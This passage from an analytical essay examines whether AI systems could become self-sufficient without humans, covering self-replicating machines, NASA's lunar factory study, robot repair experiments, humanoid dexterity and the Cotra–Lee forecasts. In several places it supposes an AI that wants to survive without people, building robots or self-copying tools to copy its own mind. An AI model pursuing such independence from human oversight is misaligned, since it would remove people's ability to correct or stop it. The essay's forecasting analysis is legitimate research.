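*E. coli* is much more independent. It can live on sugar, ammonium and a few mineral salts, and make all its amino acids and membranes from them. But it has nearly ten times as many protein genes as JCVI-syn3.0. A cell can be simple if something else supplies its complicated ingredients, while a cell that makes them itself is more complex. Lee's description combines the simplicity of a cell that is given these ingredients with the independence of one that makes them.

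### What a cell-like unit would give machines

Even so, cells have large practical advantages over any industry people have built. Ribosomes all work in much the same way, and they can make thousands of different proteins from different instructions. A cell uses the same equipment for growth, repair and reproduction. Industry needs separate plants for bearings, magnets and chips, each with its own specialised machines.

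Cells are also made mostly of common elements, such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. A bacterium can find nearly everything it needs in a drop of suitable liquid, whereas a robot contains metals from mines on several continents. Machines built from something like cells could avoid much of the mining and transport that now depends on people.

Assembly is also easier for a cell than for robots. Hofmeyr's *A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell* describes three groups of components that maintain one another. Enzymes carry out the cell's chemistry, the fluid inside the cell provides the conditions in which new proteins fold and fit together, and transporters in the membrane keep the fluid's composition right. Some proteins need helpers to fold properly, but no machine has to shape each one and attach it to its neighbours. Robots would have to spend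 working time on almost every joint and screw, which raises their upkeep ratio.

History also supports Lee's argument. Cells have kept themselves going for billions of years, while human industry has lasted for much less time and only with the help of people, who are made of cells. There is no example yet of a large system that maintains itself indefinitely without cells.

### Whether machines need one

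Machines that maintain one another don't need to be built around a cell-like unit. Evolution had to begin with something that could already reproduce, because natural selection requires reproduction. That first thing also had to be simple enough to arise without a designer. Engineers can begin with working factories and millions of people. They could build a very complicated set of machines and withdraw the people only when the machines could maintain one another. JCVI-syn3.0 began in a similar way, using the equipment of a living cell.

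Cells also depend on their surroundings. *Naturalizing relevance realization* explains that an organism can rebuild its parts only by drawing energy from its environment, and dies if it stops. Animals depend on other species too, since they need plants or microbes to make their food, and most need the oxygen that plants and some bacteria release. A robot industry that lived on sunlight and ore would therefore be at least as independent as most animals, and it would be unfair to count its need for ore as a failure but not an animal's need for food.

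A person's body has trillions of cells, many of which can divide, but it still wears out and dies. It replaces skin cells constantly but hardly replaces nerve cells, and it can't regrow worn tooth enamel. Humanity has lasted much longer than any one person because people have children. A robot industry could also last much longer than any of its robots if it kept building new ones.

The cell is a weak example of the simple self-copying unit that Lee had in mind. No molecule in a bacterium copies itself without help. Ribosomes make proteins and enzymes copy DNA, but neither can do the other's job, and both would stop without the enzymes that supply energy. Only the whole set reproduces, as in Zuse's idea of a self-reproducing workshop. Letelier and colleagues excluded from their example any molecule that catalyses its own production, because they wanted the loop to belong to the network and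 not to any single reaction.

So Lee is comparing a part with a whole when he contrasts complicated robots that need other robots with a cell that copies itself. A single robot is more like a ribosome, which also depends on other complicated machines. The proper comparison for a bacterium is an entire industry, with its mines, power stations and factories. If such an industry made and repaired everything in it, the regress would end for the same reason it ends in the cell.

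Size still makes the industry's task much harder. A minimal cell needs fewer than 500 kinds of protein, and a single kind of machine, the ribosome, makes all of them within a few hundred nanometres of where the cell needs them. An industry without anything like a ribosome would have to keep supplying a vast number of different products across thousands of kilometres.

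## Machines that have copied or repaired themselves

Nobody has built an industry that renews itself without people, but engineers have designed one. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), from a 1980 summer study, describes a factory on the Moon that would use sunlight and lunar soil to build copies of itself. Several laboratories have built much smaller machines that copy or repair themselves, but always from parts or materials that people supplied.

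### Parts, energy and control

The NASA study considers closure separately for matter, energy and information, where information means control of all the work. To fully copy itself, a factory must be able to make every one of its parts, down to the last screw. It must also make enough of each part, quickly enough. A factory that needs 5,000 bearings and makes ten a year is still far from closure.

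A version of Lee's regress also came up in the study. If the factory can't make some part, designers have to add a machine that can. But that machine has parts too, and some of those may need further machines. As with the upkeep ratio, the list of parts ends only if each kind of part adds fewer than one new kind on average. Starting with 1,000 kinds, an average of 0.8 new kinds each would give 5,000 in total.

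There are good reasons to expect the list to end. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, two engineers whom NASA cites, pointed out that all existing machines could be taken apart into a finite number of parts. Many of these parts would be common types, such as shafts, motors and wiring, and one machine can make several types. Freitas and Merkle quote a simpler argument: American factories must be able to make more factories, because otherwise the existing ones could not have been built.

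This shows that the list is finite, but it could still include everything an entire economy produces. NASA admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. American factories also have people in them. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating even if people control it. That definition is sensible for an engineer, but it doesn't answer Lee's question of whether machines could manage without people.

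### A factory for the Moon

NASA's design starts with a 100-ton "seed", roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots would spend a year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would dig up soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials. Other machines would cast parts from metal and molten rock, finish them with lasers and assemble them. The factory would use about 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough to build one copy of itself.

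The mobile robots that assemble and repair everything else account for only four of the 100 tons. If that is roughly right, a complicated factory doesn't need a huge number of repair robots. But the figure is a designer's estimate, and NASA called its own numbers crude. The estimate for the chemical plant alone ranges from 15 to 76 tons.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had aimed for 90–96% closure. The remaining 4–10% would come from Earth. Engineers call these items "vitamin parts", because an animal can make most of what its body needs but has to get vitamins from its food. Typical vitamin parts are computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. They are light and hard to make, so shipping them is cheaper than shipping the equipment to make them.

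The lunar team was more ambitious. According to Freitas and Merkle, it aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though it allowed people on Earth to control the factory. The seed therefore had to include a chip plant, which the team estimated would weigh seven tons. A single lithography machine for today's most advanced chips weighs more than 100 tons. The lunar plant might have made chips good enough to control a furnace or a digger, but we can't infer from it what making AI accelerators would take.

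### Why the last few percent are hardest

One difficulty is that machines contain small amounts of many different elements. NASA measured this with an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of product. For a single element, the ratio is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to recover, which NASA took to be 0.93.

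If a product is 30% aluminium and lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, R is 0.30 / (0.93 × 0.068), or just under 5. If the product is also 1% copper, R for copper is about 750, because lunar soil contains 14.4 parts of copper per million. When the plant extracts every element from the same soil, the amount it must dig depends on the element with the highest R. Adding 1% copper therefore means digging about 150 times as much soil.

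The study applied this to whole factories:

| What the factory is made of | Soil needed per kg for full materials closure | Soil needed for a 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s | 2,984 kg | about 298,000 tons |
| A simpler mix of 28 elements | 1,631 kg | about 163,000 tons |
| The lunar design, with 18 elements | 45 kg | 4,500 tons |

In all three cases, the factory could reach 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The remaining 10% took between ten and a thousand times as much. The table also shows how much less soil a designer needs when avoiding scarce elements. For example, the lunar factory would use aluminium wire instead of copper, with insulation spun from molten rock. Copper would be easier to obtain on Earth, where ores are hundreds of times richer in it than lunar soil.

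Precision can be a problem even when raw materials are plentiful. The silicon in chips is one of the most common elements on the Moon, but Freitas and Merkle quote an observation that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips, and put the ratio at about 35,000 to one. Bearings are difficult for similar reasons. The balls must be very hard and almost perfectly round, so making them takes instruments to check the results and special grinding machines, which themselves contain bearings.

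Closure by weight can therefore be misleading. A factory at 96% closure would need only a twenty-fifth as much material from Earth as one that made nothing itself, a large saving for a space agency. But if deliveries stopped, it would need a stockpile of vitamin parts. Each new 100-ton copy would use four tons of them, so ten doublings, from one factory to 1,024, would take about 4,100 tons. Keeping one factory going would take much less, because it would need only replacements. Imported chips are thus a more serious obstacle to growth, which Cotra's test requires, than to survival.

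One way around the problem is to avoid chips. Alex Ellery, a space engineer, proposes a self-replicating machine that would 3D-print its own electric motors and use vacuum tubes, the bulky switches in early computers, for its electronics. A factory could plausibly make vacuum tubes with much cruder equipment than chips require. Tubes might be enough to run a lathe, but a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many to sensibly replace with tubes. A superintelligent machine might therefore get self-copying tools this way, but it would still need chips to make another copy of its own mind.

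Another approach is to start with low closure and raise it gradually. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* models a lunar industry that begins with machines that are controlled from Earth and cannot fully copy themselves. The industry would need as little as 12 tons of deliveries over about 20 years. By the end, it would have at least 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, make everything itself and run without operators. Like those for the NASA factory, these results come from a model, not a working system.

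### Copies from ready-made modules

Von Neumann warned that self-copying is trivial if the parts are complex enough. NASA imagined an extreme case in which a robot "reproduces" just by plugging a missing fuse into another robot of the same type. The machines engineers have built do more than this, but most have also started with complicated parts.

The best known are the Molecubes, which *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) presented as simple robots that could physically reproduce. The journalist Peter Weiss describes them as fist-sized plastic cubes, each in two halves that swivel against each other. Every cube contains a motor, a microprocessor and electromagnets. A stack of cubes can bend over like an arm, pick up another cube and put it down elsewhere.

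According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, a robot made of four stacked cubes built a copy of itself in two and a half minutes, with some help from the half-finished copy. The robot did all the assembly but made none of the parts. Researchers programmed the sequence of movements in advance and placed new cubes at feeding points, and plates in the floor supplied the power.

Gregory Chirikjian, a roboticist then at Johns Hopkins University, told Weiss that the robot put complex parts together in a trivial way. He would have been more impressed by one that built something complex from simple parts. The objection is fair, but it also applies to his own group's work. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes a Lego robot by Suthakorn, Chirikjian and a colleague that followed lines on the ground and joined four subsystems into a working copy of itself. People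 had assembled the subsystems beforehand and loaded the program into the copy's controller.

The Molecube team later suggested that self-replication is a matter of degree. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007) explains that machines score lower on the team's measure if they make poor copies, need special surroundings or a lot of help, or have very few parts. An animal scores far higher than a two-part robot. Using this measure seems more useful than arguing about whether the Molecubes "really" reproduce, since what matters for Lee's argument is how much help they need.

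Simpler parts can cause mechanical problems. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot arm that an engineer named Moses designed from 16 kinds of snap-together parts. In principle the arm could build a copy of itself, but its structure wasn't stiff enough, and people had to help it finish. Von Neumann's grid model doesn't include this problem, because nothing in the grid can bend.

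### Robots that take parts from other robots

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) went beyond copying and tried repair. Their robots are made of motorised bars with magnets at each end. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, weighs 280 grams and can stretch by about half. A single bar can only crawl back and forth, but several can form a triangle, then a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base) that moves by toppling over. When a tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, it went down a slope about two-thirds faster.

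The team set strict rules for what it calls robot metabolism. Only other robots made of the same parts may physically help a robot grow, and the only supplies allowed are energy and more of those parts. The rules do not cover control, and in every physical experiment a person steered the robots from a keyboard or started a program that moved them.

In the repair experiment, a robot with a "dead" bar as its walking stick crawled up to a spare bar and attached itself. It dropped the dead bar, which rolled away down the slope, then toppled over twice to get into position and picked up the spare. Within about six minutes it was walking again. This is a very simple case of a robot replacing one of its own parts. But the dead bar had to shrink and let go, so one with a jammed motor might have stayed attached. Each bar's software starts this sequence when its battery runs low, and in the experiment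 the operator's system triggered it.

Robots could also help one another. One tetrahedral robot reached down through a slot, lifted a flat arrangement of bars and held it while the bars below joined up into a second tetrahedron. After many changes to the set-up, this worked three times in ten. Most failures came from operator mistakes, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections.

Better control would probably help a great deal. The operator needed long practice to fold a flat shape into a tetrahedron, and none formed in the team's 2,000 simulated runs with random commands. A superintelligent machine should be much better at this than a person with a keyboard. It would still need somebody to make the bars, and each bar contains more than $200 worth of bought materials, including motors, batteries and electronics.

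Contrary to Lee, Wyder and colleagues think robots will have to look after themselves because they will become too numerous and complicated for human engineers to maintain them all. Complexity makes maintenance harder for people and machines alike, and it isn't obvious that people would cope better. Wyder and colleagues propose building robots from a few standard modules. Any working robot can then supply spare parts, and a repairer only needs to know how to swap modules.

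This could lower the upkeep ratio by making repairs quick, but it wouldn't remove the labour of making new modules. A fleet that got its spare modules only from its own broken robots would shrink. If ten robots each had ten modules and half the modules failed, the fleet could rebuild five robots at most.

### A printer that makes some of its own parts

The RepRap is a 3D printer that builds objects from thin layers of melted plastic. It makes some of its own parts, which none of the modular robots do. Its inventor, Adrian Bowyer, deliberately left the assembly to people. Jones and colleagues explain his reasoning that machines are good at making accurate parts repeatedly, while people are good with their hands. They compare the printer to a flower and its owner to a bee, which pollinates flowers while collecting nectar. People would assemble new printers because the printers could also make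 them useful things.

*Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) describes a 3D printer that printed a set of its own parts. Sells assembled them into a second printer, which then made one of its own parts. The printer made 48% of its parts, not counting fasteners. Sells thought a redesign could soon raise this to 67%. Three new printing heads, for resin, conductive metal and flexible plastic, might eventually raise it to 94%.

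The last 6% would include motors, cables, a heating element and some of the electronics. Counting parts makes this gap look small because a plastic bracket counts as much as a microchip. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70% on its website and said future versions would print their own circuitry, but not their chips. The printer also doesn't make its own plastic. A machine at 94% would therefore depend on the chemical and chip industries as completely as one at 48%.

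People made about 4,500 of these printers in two and a half years, according to Jones and colleagues. The printers were meant to spread by printing each other, but Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that hardly any owners print other printers, because a mass-produced one costs much less.

Progress towards closure has probably been slow mainly because, while people and factories are available, it is nearly always cheaper to buy a motor than to build a machine that can make one. Few companies have had any reason to build self-sufficient machines, so the lack of such machines is weaker evidence that they are impossible than it seems. An AI that wanted to survive without people would have a reason to build them, but it would have to solve problems that nobody has yet been paid to solve.

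### Clusters of frog cells

Xenobots are tiny clusters of living frog cells. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took stem cells from frog embryos and let them clump into balls of about 3,000 cells. The balls grew tiny hairs that let them swim. The team put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimmers within five days. No new swimmers formed in dishes without the original balls, so the loose cells weren't forming them on their own.

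People supplied the loose cells and moved each new generation to a fresh dish. Even with this help, the balls produced only one further generation in four of five trials, and two in the fifth. Each generation was smaller than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim.

The team used a computer search to find a better starting shape, which turned out to be a C. When researchers shaped the first generation this way by hand, the line of clusters lasted up to four generations. But the offspring were still balls and didn't inherit the improvement. In von Neumann's terms, the clusters had no description of the new shape to pass on.

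Xenobots show that a machine with simple behaviour can gather material into something like itself. They are much weaker evidence on whether robots can do without biology, because a loose frog cell already contains the DNA, ribosomes and enzymes that do nearly all the work of building a xenobot. The cell is therefore a far more complex starting part than a Molecube.

### Factories that use robots to build robots

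Fanuc, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, uses its own robots to help build more of them. It still employs thousands of people and buys chips and many other components from suppliers. The robots do repeated tasks in a factory that people designed, equipped and maintain. Although the plant is automated, it is a poor example of closure, which is a system's ability to make and maintain all its own parts.

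A much older factory came closer to closure in materials. Freitas and Merkle describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which Ford began building in 1918. It turned iron ore, coal, limestone, timber and rubber, mostly from Ford's own mines, forests and plantations, into finished cars. Ford made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines and came close to making every part of its cars.

River Rouge needed tens of thousands of workers to do this, and it produced cars rather than copies of itself. Its history suggests that one organisation can bring most of a supply chain together with enough effort. However, cars of that time contained no microchips, and a company trying to do the same for AI accelerators would have to replace many more suppliers.

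### From modules to raw materials

The table lists these machines by the complexity of what people gave them, with the most complex materials first.

| Machine | What people supplied | What the machine did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenobots | Living frog cells | Pushed the cells into piles, which grew into new swimmers | Prepared the cells and moved offspring to new dishes |
| Lego robot | Four finished subsystems | Found them and joined them together | Assembled and programmed the subsystems |
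| Molecubes | Cubes with motors and processors | Stacked the cubes into a copy | Placed the cubes and programmed the movements |
| Truss robots | Motorised bars with batteries | Joined bars together and replaced one | Steered the robots |
| RepRap | Plastic, motors, electronics and other hardware | Printed about half its parts | Assembled and adjusted the copy |
| NASA's lunar factory (never built) | A 100-ton seed, then only lunar soil and sunlight | Would make and assemble all its own parts | Might control it from Earth |

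Robots have been able to assemble copies of themselves from complex modules for more than 20 years, and with the right modules it takes minutes. Jones and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had made a machine that could copy itself from raw materials without help, and that still appears to be true. Outside biology, only human industry as a whole, including the people who work in it, makes all its own parts from raw materials.

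This record supports Lee's fifth premise, that machines have nothing like the cell, at least for now. It doesn't support the endless chain in his fourth. These projects stopped at particular difficulties, such as making motors and chips, holding parts steady, or finding the right sequence of movements. None failed because each repairer needed a more complicated repairer.

Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer at General Dynamics, suggested a way to move down the table in steps. As Freitas and Merkle describe his plan, engineers would begin with a robot that copies itself from a few very complex parts. They would then double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each, and try again, until they succeeded with primitive parts or met an obstacle they couldn't overcome. Thirteen doublings would take them from the four cubes of a Molecube robot to the roughly 32,000 parts that Jones and colleagues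 cite for the chassis of von Neumann's floating machine.

The work changes over the thirteen steps. At first, a robot only has to click cubes together. Later it has to fit gears, thread cables and tighten thousands of small screws, then find out why the finished machine doesn't work. People do most of these jobs today, and a robot that could do them would be useful long before it could copy itself.

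## Can general-purpose robots take over the work?

The breakthrough that Lee thought unlikely in 2014 would be a robot that could do maintenance jobs almost anywhere, such as threading a cable, freeing a stuck bolt or working out why a pump has stopped. It would need capable hands and an AI that could use them on a machine it had never seen. Its body would have to last for years and cost little to repair, and factories would have to make millions of these robots. The best-funded attempts are humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people so that they can use the same doors, ladders and tools. By late 2026 companies were making tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but they were still struggling to build capable hands and limit wear.

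### Hands and touch

Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, calls it fantasy to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. He also sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but his argument is detailed enough to judge on its merits.

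Researchers have been trying to give robots useful hands since 1961. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks, none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

Companies building humanoid robots hope machine learning will solve the control problem. They record people doing a task, mostly on video, and train a neural network to produce the same movements. Similar methods worked very well for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that in those cases engineers first put the data into a suitable form, often with techniques developed for other purposes. Speech recognition, for example, splits sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.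 Brooks therefore thinks companies training robots on video alone are collecting the wrong data.

People rely on touch more than they notice. Brooks describes a test from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

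Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from videos that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding T-shirts, which may be why so many robots do it, but far too imprecise for plugging in a network cable.

A reader of Brooks's essay objected that a robot needn't feel things the way a person does. It could combine infrared, ultrasound, temperature and motion sensors, and learn the task from those. Brooks replied that he had nothing against any of those solutions and was only saying that ordinary cameras won't be enough. Collier raised the same possibility as the reader when Cotra and Lee debated self-sufficient AI in *Asterisk*, comparing it to self-driving cars that use radar and lidar (laser distance measurement) to make up for the limits of cameras.

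This concession reduces the argument to a criticism of a training method, which companies can change, and leaves open what robots could eventually do. Brooks still expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He also told another reader that some of the sensors have to be in the robot's skin, where it touches things. This seems right for repair work, since a technician often has to reach behind a panel and find a connector by feel.

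Another reader pointed out that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that she works in law and that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or hospital ward requires. He added that the companies promise robots that can fill existing jobs without anyone rearranging the workplace.

An AI whose only goal was to keep its own machines running wouldn't have to meet that standard. It could redesign the machines to suit clumsy robots, with larger connectors and guides that steer each screw into its hole. Lee similarly suggested in *Asterisk* that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after somebody had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. But the existing power stations and chip plants were built for human fingers, and someone would have to keep them running during the conversion.

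### Bodies or minds

Cotra asked Lee whether humanoids are of little use because they have bad bodies or bad brains. She leans towards brains, which she thinks were also the problem with self-driving cars. If she is right, a better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful, because a software update can reach all of them at once.

Letting a skilled person control the robot remotely could show whether its body or its AI is the problem. If the person does the job well, the body is good enough and the problem is the AI. The results so far aren't encouraging for Cotra. Holson notes that operators can do little with a robot's fingers beyond opening and closing them, and get no useful sense of force or touch. However, part of the trouble is the link between the operator and the robot, and an AI connected directly to the motors and sensors wouldn't have that problem.

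Humanoid robots have done factory work after engineers prepared them for a single task. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's robots loaded sheet metal into a welding fixture in South Carolina. They worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. They had to place each part to within five millimetres, which is more precise than Holson's estimate, but they repeated the same task all day.

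Figure wanted its robots to place all three parts of each load correctly more than 99% of the time, with no human interventions, but Assembly Magazine noted that the company didn't publish how often they succeeded. Figure's other numbers work out to about 30,000 loads, with an average of 150 seconds of running time per load against a target of 84. The robots may have spent much of the extra time waiting for the rest of the line.

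Even a robot that met the 99% target would leave errors for somebody to fix. At 84 seconds a load, a ten-hour shift has about 430 loads, so a robot that only just met the target would get about four of them wrong. Repairs are harder to complete without error because they involve many steps in a row. If a repair has 50 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the repair about 61% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it completes the repair 99.5% of the time. Lee pointed out that Waymo's self-driving cars were handling 99% of situations ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining improvement would take.

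The time it takes to teach a robot a new job may matter more than how well it does an old one. The Chinese company AgiBot, which makes more humanoids than anyone else, needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running and one to two weeks for each further copy, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Minfin's *400 тысяч роботов на заводах Toyota* (2026) reports that Toyota's experimental robot ELEY learned to fold T-shirts after about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks. Toyota plans to share what its robots learn between factories in different countries.

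Learning a skill therefore takes much more effort than copying it. This suits a production line, where thousands of robots do the same thing, much better than it suits maintenance. If a particular fault occurs once a month at a plant, technicians there would take 125 years to demonstrate the repair 1,500 times.

Robots can practise deliberately instead. Tesla has no large fleet of working robots to collect data from, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids rehearse a wide range of tasks at its Optimus Academy, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Rehearsal works for faults that somebody has thought of, but a robot would have to work out how to handle any others on the spot, as a good technician does.

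In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that once AI systems are doing AI research, they will probably produce successors that learn new skills, including physical ones, from a tiny fraction of the data today's systems need. If ELEY's 1,500 repetitions fell to 15, a robot could learn a rare repair in an afternoon. Much of her disagreement with Lee depends on whether this happens, because it would remove most of the difficulty of unfamiliar work and leave only that of the hardware.

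### Wear and repair

Lee also doubts that robots will be durable enough. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He argues that nobody will find a robot worth using if a motor in its elbow fails every week and it has to go back to the factory.

Manufacturers have the same worry. In October 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that Tesla had begun making its Optimus robot on its main production line but wouldn't deliver any to other companies until around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He said the AI, the mechanical design and the reliability all needed work, including making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. He agreed with one of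 his engineers that the hand was the main problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant rubbing, and they can't heal as skin does.

Lee's regress returns if robots last only a month. The hypothetical robot in the earlier upkeep calculation took 2,000 hours of robot labour to build. If it wore out after a month of continuous work, or about 730 hours, building it would take 2.7 times as much labour as it supplied, and no number of robots could keep the fleet going.

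The result is very different if only the hands wear out. If a new pair takes 200 hours of robot labour to make and fit, replacing them every month would add about 0.27 to the upkeep ratio, which is a large but sustainable increase. If the hands came off easily, a robot could also replace a whole hand without being dexterous enough to repair one. Making new hands would still require machines that can cut very small gears, and Tesla's engineers said they were concerned about the reliability of the custom gears in their robot hands.

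Complexity does make durability harder to achieve, as Lee said in 2014. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). If the failure of any part stopped the robot, the average part could fail only once in five million hours, or about 570 years, for the robot to run 500 hours between breakdowns. Brackets and screws may well last that long, but motors, gears and cables have to be much better than those in a typical prototype, or the designer has to use fewer of them.

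The forearm, where motors, electronics and wiring share a small, hot space, was the part of Figure's robot that failed most often at BMW. For its next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Routine improvements like this are a reason to expect robots to become more durable as companies use them more. But Figure says only that hardware failures were "minimal", and 1,250 hours of operation is a sixteenth of the 20,000-hour life assumed in the earlier example. Figure then retired that generation because it had a newer one, so nobody will learn how long those robots would have lasted.

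Walking also causes wear and accidents. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid, because its legs can hit them very hard if it falls. At a site without people, a fall could still damage the robot or a rack of servers. Wheels avoid much of the problem. ELEY has wheels and two-fingered grippers, and Brooks expects that in 15 years most machines called humanoids will look more like ELEY than like a person.

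### How many there are

Market researchers agree that production of humanoid robots is rising very fast but disagree on the totals. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, as ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports. American companies are far behind. In 2025, Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

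Most of these robots don't do anything like maintenance. By Counterpoint's count, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training-data collection, and about 19% to jobs such as guiding visitors. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%, but that category presumably includes entertainment, such as robots that theme parks rent for shows.

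The third quarter was similar. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports another 16,000 shipments, with most of the growth in parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were still running trials. Counterpoint Research's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. That would now require a very sudden change.

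Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs and output become quite predictable once mass production is under way. The projections in the table start from the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expects for 2026. The slower rate is the one needed to reach IDC's (2026) forecast of 510,000 a year in 2030.

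| By the end of | Total made if output doubles every year | Total made if output grows 79% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| 2034 | 26 million | 12 million |
| 2036 | 102 million | 38 million |
| 2040 | 1.6 billion | 385 million |

Lee thinks the world would need 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. The doubling column gives roughly the same answer, counting from 2026. So Lee and Cotra largely agree about how fast factories can scale up production of a robot that works, but they disagree about whether the robots now being built are good enough to start from. Lee thinks a good prototype doesn't exist yet, whereas Cotra thinks today's robot bodies might be good enough if the AI controlling them were better.

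The totals also leave out robots that have worn out. Tesla designed its first Optimus line to make a million robots a year. If each robot lasted five years, the line could keep five million working. If each lasted a month, it could keep only about 83,000 working. A factory's output could therefore do 60 times as much work if its robots lasted five years instead of a month.

### The last 1% of tasks

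Even good humanoids might not take over all the work, because a simpler machine is cheaper for most tasks. Lee gives the example of a fixed robot that does 90% of a job while a person sets the box of parts next to it. Paying that person costs less than buying a robot that can walk over and fetch the box. He therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time.

Toyota has estimated that it and its suppliers could need about 400,000 new robots from 2028. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that most would be conventional industrial machines, many of them replacements for old equipment. Some news reports had given the impression that they would be humanoids. Toyota's plant in Woodstock, Ontario, has had seven humanoids at work since April 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához,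 egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026).

Outside factories, the last 1% can be in awkward places as well as distant ones, such as the mine in Chile that Lee mentions. His other examples include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them.

Lee also doubts that a working machine spreads as fast as its makers expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled pavement robots delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, but he suspected repairs, the need for people to look after the robots, and thin profits.

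This is a good argument about what companies will buy while workers are available, but a weaker one about what machines could do without workers. As with self-copying printers, an AI preparing to survive alone might pay for robots that no company would buy, even if they were slow, expensive and idle most of the time.

Cotra expects ordinary commercial pressure to bring about much of this anyway. In her January 2026 post on self-sufficient AI, she wrote that once AI systems can handle every part of their own production, AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers will race to let them. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. That seems optimistic for the many small suppliers that Collier asked about, unless the same robot can work at all of them.

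### The forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. She explained the second forecast in her January post, writing that AI systems could probably survive and grow for centuries if a plague killed every human in early 2036.

In *Asterisk*, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

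| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | possible | not plausible |
| Within 10 years | more than 50% | not plausible |
| Within 20 years | no figure given | less than 10% |
| Median | under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | no figure given | 10 to 20% |

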